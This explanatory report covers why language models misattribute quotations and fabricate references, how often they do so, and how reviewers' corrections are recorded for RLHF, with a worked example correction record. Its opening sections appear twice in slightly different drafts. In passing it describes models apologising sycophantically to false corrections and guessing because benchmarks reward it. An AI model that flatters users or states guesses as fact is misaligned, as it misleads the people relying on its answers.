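# Training language models on human corrections of factual errors, and what RLHF does to repeated mistakes

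## What are misattributions and fabrications, and why do models repeat them?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots, search summaries and writing assistants all run on these models. A model's false statements usually read as smoothly as its true ones, so organisations that depend on the output employ people to check it. This report calls these people reviewers, though they are also known as validators, labelers or annotators. Developers can use reviewers' corrections to train the model further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements of a model's answers to change how it answers in future. How well this works on factual errors depends on the kind of error and its cause.

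A misattribution credits a real statement, finding or quotation to the wrong person or source, such as attributing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to Spinoza. A fabrication corresponds to nothing real. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is plausible for the field but wrong, and the other two gave different wrong titles. Misattributions and fabrications are both hallucinations, the general term for false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. The two errors can also occur together, as when a model lists invented co-authors alongside a real paper's first author, or attributes an invented paper to a real scientist.

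Errors also differ by whether the model had a text to work from. If a user pastes in an article and the summary changes a number, that is a closed-domain error, meaning the output conflicts with a text in the model's input. The invented dissertation is an open-domain error, a false claim about the world with no text in the input to check it against. (Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for nearly the same distinction.) For a reviewer, the two differ mainly in how much work they take to check. The reviewer can compare a summary with the article, but has to search for a reference and, if nothing turns up, decide how much searching is enough.

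### How common the errors are

The clearest figure on misquotation comes from a BBC study of February 2025. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news, and had its journalists assess the answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations the assistants took from BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the article. This figure does not separate real quotations with altered words from quotations that nobody said. The journalists also found factual errors in 19% of answers.

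A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC followed in October 2025, with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessing 2,709 answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's, a far higher share than for the other three assistants. The EBU and BBC report improvement since the first study but warn against comparing the multi-publisher results with it directly. For questions specific to the BBC, ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The answers came from free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, so these results don't describe the models of 2026. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*,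 reports a more recent analysis that covers factual claims in general rather than only quotations, and in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the source cited for it.

There is better and newer data on invented references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They then looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. The rate for individual models ran from 10.2% to 98.4%, and for the five models released in 2026 it was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses; 21.3% of the references it did supply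 were fabrications.

The same study also found many misattributions. When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but the right list of authors only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually correct and the rest were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Checking only that the papers exist would miss this difference.

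These rates come from hard conditions, in which the prompts demanded a complete reference, the models had no search tool, and 50 of the 69 passages came from places where a fabricated reference had already appeared in print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many invented references reach readers, using 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match any database for ordinary reasons such as typing errors, so they measured the share that failed before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. If the August trend held to the end of the year, the four collections they studied received about 146,932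 invented references in 2025.

Counting papers instead of references gives larger percentages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three computational linguistics conferences in which the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a report that found at least one hallucination in 60 of 300 sampled submissions to ICLR 2026. The invented share is a third for a model's references but well under 1% in most of the collections that Zhao and colleagues studied. Several things could explain this gap, including that authors still find most references themselves, many assistants can search, and people catch some of the inventions.

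### Where invented facts come from

Explaining these errors requires a few training terms. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces for a given input. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. This produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights further so that the model learns to reproduce example answers. RLHF adjusts them towards answers that score highly on a reward learned from human judgements. Post-training means all training after pretraining.

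Models sometimes repeat falsehoods because they train on them. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make things up even if every sentence in its training text were true, and their argument predicts which facts the model is likely to get wrong.

They start from an easier task than writing: given a plausible statement, say whether it is valid. The test statements are half true ones from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Any language model can double as a classifier for this task, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then the rate at which the base model generates errors satisfies

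err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability that the real text gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions. So a base model that cannot tell true from false statements of some kind will also write false ones.

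Birthdays are the standard example of facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. How often the model errs therefore depends on how much of this patternless material it has seen. To estimate the error rate, Kalai and colleagues extend a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The result draws on Alan Turing's work. He estimated the chance that the next observation will be new by taking the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. In training text, the share of arbitrary facts that appear once can likewise be used to estimate how many are missing, and a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly that share. If 20% of the birthdays in the training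 text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should still get Einstein's right, because his birthday appears so often.

This also explains why fabrications can be wrong in the detail that matters most and correct in the rest. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which the fabricated references always combined a real journal with a nonexistent article. Journal names recur far more often than article titles. The invented coauthors in Topaz and colleagues' data may have a similar origin, since writers often cite a paper by its first author alone, but their study did not test this.

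These limits do not apply to the models people actually use, which have gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues state that a system could avoid hallucination altogether by answering a fixed list of questions and abstaining (saying that it does not know) on all others. They argue that post-training does not achieve this because of how models are tested. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth nothing, so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and the tenth gives abstention partial credit at best. Developers who choose models by these scores will unintentionally choose models that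 guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds an experiment. Four frontier models answered 4,326 short factual questions twice each. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did correct ones, because some of the discarded answers had been right. A developer who adopted this safeguard would see their model drop on any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The experiment establishes that this penalty exists, but it can't show how far the penalty has shaped the models on the market, because that depends on decisions inside companies.

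Models can misidentify a person even when they appear to know the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist the text described. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Over 2,925 questions, when the candidates appeared by name only, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% depending on the model and its settings. Many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the text describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the options are Fermi and Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because his name and the theory are mentioned together so often.

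Hu and colleagues attribute this to frequent associations outweighing the details of the prompt. The behaviour itself doesn't depend on their proof of this explanation, which seems weak to me. The proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to what they set out to prove.

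## What are misattributions and fabrications, and why do models repeat them?

A large language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one short piece at a time. Chatbots, search summaries and writing assistants all use such models. Their false statements usually read as smoothly as their true ones, so organisations that depend on the output employ reviewers (also called validators, labelers or annotators) to check it. Developers can use reviewers' corrections in training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements of a model's answers to change how it answers in future. How well this works on factual errors depends on the kind of error and what caused it.

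A misattribution credits a real statement, finding or quotation to the wrong person or source, as when Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" is credited to Spinoza. A fabrication refers to something that doesn't exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of the lead author's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is plausible for his field but wrong. The other two gave different wrong titles. Both misattribution and fabrication are kinds of hallucination, the general term for false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact. The two can overlap. A model can name a real paper and its real first author but invent the coauthors, or it can credit an invented paper to a real scientist.

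Errors also differ in whether the model had a text to work from. If a user pastes in an article and the summary changes a number, that is a closed-domain error, because the output conflicts with a text in the model's input. The invented dissertation is an open-domain error, a false claim about the world with no text in the input to check it against. (Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for nearly the same distinction.) For a reviewer, the two differ mostly in the work needed to check them. The reviewer can compare a summary with the article, but has to search for a reference and, if the search finds nothing, decide how much searching is enough.

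### How common the errors are

The clearest figure for quotations comes from a February 2025 BBC study. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news, and had its journalists assess the answers. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. That figure combines altered quotations with invented ones, which a careful reviewer would count separately. The journalists also found that 19% of answers introduced factual errors.

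In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a larger follow-up study, in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers from AI assistants. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, 31% of the answers had significant sourcing problems, the most common kind of fault. Gemini's rate was 72%, far higher than those of the other three assistants. The EBU and BBC report improvement since the first study but warn against comparing the multi-publisher results with it directly. ASIS International reports that, on questions specific to the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The answers came from free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, so these results don't describe the models of 2026. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual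 claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports a more recent analysis that covered factual claims generally, not just quotations. It found that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the source that the summary cited.

There is better and newer data on invented references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They then looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. The rate for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and for the five models released in 2026 it was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of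 its responses. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated.

The same study also found misattributions in references to real papers. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time and the correct year 95.8%, but the correct list of authors only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was correct and the rest were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Checking only that the papers exist would miss this difference.

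These rates were measured under hard conditions. The prompts demanded a complete reference, the models had no search tool, and 50 of the 69 passages came from places where a fabricated reference had already appeared in print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many invented references reach readers, using 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references match no database for other reasons, such as formatting, so they measured the share that failed to match before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science, law and the humanities. If the August trend held to the end of the year, the four collections studied added an estimated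 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Counting papers instead of references gives larger percentages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three computational linguistics conferences, where the share of papers with invented references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites a report that 60 of 300 sampled ICLR 2026 submissions contained at least one hallucination. Still, invented references make up well under 1% of the total in most of the collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, far below the third found among a model's own references. Plausible reasons are that authors still find many references themselves, many assistants can search, and people catch some of the inventions.

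### Where invented facts come from

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what text it produces for a given input. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. The result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the weights further so that the model learns to reproduce example answers. RLHF adjusts them again to favour answers that score highly with a reward model. This is a second model that has learned from human judgements to score answers as reviewers would. Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining.

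Models sometimes repeat falsehoods because they were trained on them. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make things up even if every sentence in its training text were true, and their argument can be used to predict which facts the model will get wrong.

They start from an easier task than writing: given a plausible statement, say whether it is valid. The test statements are half true ones from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Any language model can double as a classifier for this task, by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then the rate at which the base model generates errors satisfies

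err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of statements that the classifier gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one aspect of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For the statements above the threshold, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities for those statements would improve its predictions. So a base model that cannot tell true from false statements of some kind will also write false ones.

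Birthdays are the standard example. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from anyone else's, and each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one. How often the model errs depends on how often such facts appear in the training text, so it should get Einstein's widely repeated birthday right. To estimate the error rate, the paper extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Alan Turing estimated the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Applied to training text, this method uses facts that appear once as a proxy for facts that don't appear at all. The error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once,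 a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This also helps explain why fabricated references look real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the fabricated references always combined a real journal with a nonexistent article. Journal names recur much more often than article titles. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references have on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, as one would expect if models fill gaps with frequent names. The invented coauthors in the biomedical test may have a similar origin, since writers often cite a paper by its first author alone, but the study did not test this.

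This does not have to hold for the models people use, which have gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues say that a system could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that post-training does not achieve this because of how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth nothing, so guessing always gives a better expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way and the tenth gives partial credit at best for abstaining. Developers who choose models by these scores will unintentionally favor models that guess.

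A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which four frontier models answered 4,326 short factual questions twice each. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did correct ones, so a developer who adopted this safeguard would drop on any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The experiment shows that this penalty exists, but it can't show how much the penalty has shaped the models on the market, because that depends on decisions inside companies.

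Models can give wrong answers even when they have learned the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist the text described. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ran from 2.50% to 37.23%, depending on the model and its settings, when the candidates appeared by name only. Many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate questions correctly. In one of the paper's examples, the text describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the options are Fermi and Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because the theory and his name occur together so often.

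Hu and colleagues attribute this to frequent associations overpowering the details of the prompt. Their formal proof adds little support, since it assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to the conclusion it is meant to prove. The behaviour itself doesn't depend on the proof, and it is consistent with the birthday argument, which gives a minimum error rate but allows for other causes of error. A correction can supply a missing fact, but it may do little if the model already produces the fact when asked directly but not when asked a harder question that depends on it.

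### Why the same error comes back

Suppose a user objects to an invented reference and receives an apology with a better reference. The exchange doesn't change the model's weights, which stay fixed until developers train it again. The correction exists only as text in the chat, where it is part of the input for the next reply, and a new chat normally starts without it. Some products save notes and insert them into later chats, but this changes only the input, not the weights. The apology isn't evidence of learning either. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that RLHF induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, so a model can apologize in the same way when the user's correction is false.

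So far, models seem mostly to invent false references afresh rather than copy them from their training text, even though many invented references now appear in published papers. Topaz and colleagues compared models' answers for 50 passages with the fabricated reference that each passage originally carried. The answers barely resembled those references. Title similarity averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases. Some of the 26 models date from 2023 and could hardly have trained on recent papers, so copying may still turn up in later models.

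At each step in writing an answer, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. A given error may appear in only some of them, and some errors appear far more often than others.

A systematic error recurs on most attempts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 in ten independent trials; the answer is 1. The model fails partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. A sporadic error appears only on some attempts, because the model splits its probability between the right answer and one or more wrong ones.

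A recurrence rate, the share of corrected errors that reappear when someone asks again, depends on whether one counts any wrong answer or only the old one. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The model failed consistently even though its answer changed, and a correction that rules out one of those dates leaves 363 other wrong ones. Part of a fabrication can also recur while the rest changes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* recounts a test in which ChatGPT, on a second request, returned the same invented titles with different years and different wrong identifiers.

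Sporadic errors also make it hard to tell whether a correction worked. If a model makes a mistake in one attempt out of ten, there is about a 59% chance that five new attempts will all avoid it even without a correction. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

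## How is a reviewer's correction recorded?

To find out later whether a correction worked, a developer needs to know exactly what the model got wrong and how the reviewer established it. Much of the feedback that developers collect contains far less than that. An invented example makes the forms of feedback easier to compare. A user asks a model who wrote that the map is not the territory, and wants a source. The model answers:

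> Bertrand Russell wrote that the map is not the territory (B. Russell, "Maps and Their Objects", Mind, vol. 36, 1936, pp. 211–229).

The line comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American scholar who founded general semantics, a theory of language and thought. *Mind* is a real philosophy journal, but the article does not exist. The answer therefore contains one misattribution and one fabrication.

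### From a thumbs-down to a rewritten answer

A thumbs-down gives the developer the least information. It shows that somebody disliked the answer, but not whether the problem was the wrong author, the missing article or the tone. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users who have opted out of training can still send these ratings, and each rating covers the entire conversation, so the error could be anywhere in it. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for a ChatGPT update, and *Expanding on sycophancy* lists this as one of several changes that may together have made the model more sycophantic.

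Some products also ask for a reason. After a thumbs-down in ChatGPT, the user can tap "Select an issue". If a product offers a reason such as "not factual" and the user picks it, the developer knows the complaint is about truth. The flag still doesn't show which claim is false, and users can be wrong. Someone who believes Russell wrote the line might flag an answer that correctly names Korzybski.

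In a ranking, a reviewer orders two or more answers to the same prompt by preference. If one answer names Russell and another names Korzybski, the reviewer may prefer the second because it is correct, or only because it is easier to read. If both name Russell, the reviewer still has to put one first, and the ranking doesn't show the developer that both are wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out that annotators also struggle to compare long answers that mix different kinds of fault.

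With a yes-or-no error label, the reviewer judges each answer on its own, so two wrong answers can both get a "yes". Reviewers need a rule for what counts as an error. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting false output, labeled a false claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but treated a wrong answer given with hesitation as an ordinary error. Without such a rule, a wrong answer that warns the user gets the same label as one stated as fact. The label also doesn't show how many errors an answer contains. In the example, one "yes" covers both errors, and the label would still be "yes" if a later version of the model named Korzybski but kept the invented article.

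Marking each faulty passage and labeling it with an error type solves that problem. The developer can then see that there are two errors, where each one is, and that they are of different types. But the marks and labels don't include the correct information, such as the name that should replace "Bertrand Russell".

A written critique can add the reason and often the remedy, such as that the line is Korzybski's and that the article can't be found. But people tend to write about whatever strikes them first, and they may be asked to mention only one problem. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to address only the most important shortcoming of a summary. An annotator who followed that instruction here would leave one error unrecorded. Someone also has to turn the critique into a better answer. For *HelpSteer3*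 (2025), a dataset with more than 7,000 annotators, one group wrote the feedback and a separate group edited the answers to match it.

A rewritten answer contains the text the model should have produced. By comparing the two versions, a developer can find every word that changed, but can't tell which changes corrected a fact and which changed only the style, or why the reviewer trusted the new version. Writing an answer from scratch also takes longer than marking errors or comparing answers. Wu and colleagues' annotators took about 6 minutes per question to mark errors and about the same to compare answers, whereas an earlier project reported about 15 minutes to write an answer.

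### A complete correction record

Each form leaves something out, so a useful record combines several. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template, designed for 4,000 Arabic questions and a model's answers to them. It stores the question, the answer, the name of the model and a verified reference answer. For each error, it adds the exact passage, its position and a written explanation. Annotators mark the shortest passage that still identifies the error and make a separate entry for each independent error, so a false reference and an invented quotation in the same answer get two entries. The published format has no separate field for evidence or for the reviewers' decisions, so the record below adds them.

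The two entries share these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number | 0417 |
| Prompt | Who wrote that the map is not the territory? Give a source. |
| Full answer | As quoted above |
| Model and settings | Example-LM 3, no web search |
| Date of answer | 2 October 2026 |
| Text supplied to the model | None, so both errors are open-domain |
| Corrected answer | Alfred Korzybski wrote that the map is not the territory (A. Korzybski, Science and Sanity, 1933). |

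The remaining fields describe one error each. Everything in them is invented except Korzybski's book and the dates of the journal.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty passage | Bertrand Russell | B. Russell, "Maps and Their Objects", Mind, vol. 36, 1936, pp. 211–229 |
| Position in the answer | Characters 0 to 16 | Characters 58 to 128 |
| Error type | Misattribution | Fabrication |
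| Explanation | The line is a shortened form of a sentence by Korzybski | No such article exists |
| Evidence | Korzybski, *Science and Sanity* (1933): "A map is not the territory it represents". Scan of the page attached | No match for the title or close variants in Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. No such article in a bibliography of Russell's works or in the contents lists of *Mind* for 1927 and 1936. Volume 36 dates from 1927, not 1936 |
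| Corrected text | Alfred Korzybski | A. Korzybski, Science and Sanity, 1933 |
| First reviewer | Misattribution | Fabrication |
| Second reviewer | Misattribution | Cannot be verified, because the databases may lack articles from the 1930s |
| Final decision | Misattribution | Fabrication, after a third reviewer checked the journal's contents lists |

(Positions follow Bekhouche and colleagues' convention. Counting starts at zero, and the second number is the first character after the passage.)

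The error type affects the repair. If the reviewer had filed the second error as another wrong author, the obvious fix would have been to change "B. Russell" to "A. Korzybski", which would have credited Korzybski with an article that nobody wrote. An editor can replace a wrong name but has to remove an invented item, a distinction that Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) also draw in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. The book in the second entry is therefore a new source for the corrected claim, not a repaired version of the old reference.

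### Proving that a reference does not exist

For the first entry, the reviewer only has to find the page of Korzybski's book that contains the sentence, because the book came out three years before the supposed article. Russell could still have written the same thing earlier, but the model's output included no earlier source, and a reviewer can't be expected to read everything Russell published to rule that out.

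The second entry is harder because no single page can show that an article doesn't exist. The reviewer has to search the places where the article would appear if it were real, and the result is only as reliable as those sources. Mishra and colleagues likewise note that one reference is usually enough to show that a name is wrong, while identifying a made-up item requires checking several sources.

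Automatic reference checkers can make mistakes because the databases they search have gaps. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references, 71 of them genuine. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the genuine references and missed between 1 and 15 of the 33 problematic ones. Some of these errors occurred because the software misread references when extracting them from PDFs. Crossref also indexes older work poorly, so *MagTrace* (2026), a project that checks citations in a similar way, searches OpenAlex after Crossref. For an article supposedly from 1936, the journal's contents lists are better evidence than either database.

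A DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) that leads nowhere doesn't prove that the paper is fabricated, because a model can attach a made-up DOI to a real paper. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who assess dissertations, has them flag a reference with a dead DOI immediately. *MagTrace* treats whether the DOI works and whether the paper exists as separate questions. This is better for a correction record, since a reference to a real paper needs a new DOI instead of deletion. Once a reviewer has found the paper, the dissertation guide has them compare its authors, year, journal and page numbers with the reference, which catches references that are partly real.

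*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference in a published paper that had a real title but gave the wrong year and named three people who had not written the work. Denny and colleagues count this as a hallucinated reference, but in a record like the one above it would be a misattribution, because the work exists.

In their own study, they searched computing education papers for invented references and treated a missing database match only as a reason to look further, because the index might be incomplete or the title badly formatted. They then searched by hand for each of 464 candidates, which included references with suspicious author lists. If the first reviewer found no credible record, a second searched again. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if these searches failed and it also contained something demonstrably false, such as impossible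 page numbers. This last condition gives the reviewer positive evidence to show. For the missing Russell article, that evidence could include the publication year of volume 36 of *Mind*, which anyone can confirm was 1927. However, the count would miss a carefully constructed fabrication with no checkable mistakes.

Databases can also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the mistake was in the ACM's digital copy. A reviewer who trusted the database would have replaced a correct reference with a wrong one.

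### Annotation schemes, agreement and cost

The best-known labeling project behind RLHF collected much less than this for each answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors labeled the output of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. OpenAI chose them with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful output, which is a different skill from checking references. The contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36.

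For evaluation, contractors also gave answers a quality score from 1 to 7 and a set of yes-or-no labels, including one for hallucination. The reward model learned from the rankings alone. Ouyang and colleagues used the hallucination label for closed-domain tasks, so it would not have covered an invented source for an open question like the one about the map. When goals conflicted, they told contractors to put helpfulness first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A contractor following the training instructions could have ranked a helpful answer with a doubtful claim above a cautious one.

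InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of preferences, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.47 for preferences between long answers. Moderate agreement may be normal when people have to weigh accuracy, clarity and completeness in a single choice.

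Passage-level schemes record narrower judgments. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators check nearly 18,000 answers against the texts the models had received. Annotators labeled each faulty passage as either conflicting with the text or adding something baseless, and marked the fault as evident or subtle. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers as a whole and on 78.8% of passages.

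Mishra and colleagues dealt with open-domain errors, for which annotators had to consult the web. Three of their six types are contradictions of known facts, in which the error lies in a name or similar detail, in a relation between things, or in the whole sentence. The others are invented items, subjective claims and unverifiable claims. In the map example, "Bertrand Russell" would be an entity error and the article an invented one. Agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. (The paper mentions kappa but gives percentages, so it's unclear whether these figures already allow for chance.)

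Bekhouche and colleagues use five broad error types and 22 narrow ones, including "Wrong Source Attribution" and "Fabricated Source", which match the two entries in the example almost exactly. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on whether an answer contained any error, 0.86 on the broad type and 0.80 on the narrow type. Some of this drop comes from overlapping types. The name Russell fits "Wrong Source Attribution", but it also fits "Entity Error", which covers a wrong person given in place of the verified answer. For a developer who mainly needs to separate misattributions from fabrications, a long list of types could create more disagreement than the extra detail justifies.

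Agreement between annotators seems to depend more on access to the right answer than on the number of categories. The *Halluscoring 2026* annotators worked from verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa on a yes-or-no label was at least 0.94 for each of the 17 models. Much of the difficulty in the other schemes may be finding out what is true.

Annotators also find it hard to agree on where an error begins and ends. *Enoki* (2026) reports that they often mark a whole phrase when only a word or two is wrong. Wu and colleagues found little agreement on exact boundaries but reasonable agreement on which sentences contained a factual error, so they used the sentence as their unit. A record can keep the exact passage for the person making the repair and still let reviewers be compared sentence by sentence.

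Marking passages takes little more time or money than ranking answers. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 455 seconds to compare two answers, mark what they liked or disliked and give reasons, against 419 seconds for the comparison alone. Wu and colleagues paid an average of $1.65 per example for either task. But in both projects the annotators had the relevant documents in front of them. Mishra and colleagues' annotators had to check claims against the web, and they report about 10 minutes and $3.50 per answer. Proving that a reference doesn't exist could easily take longer.

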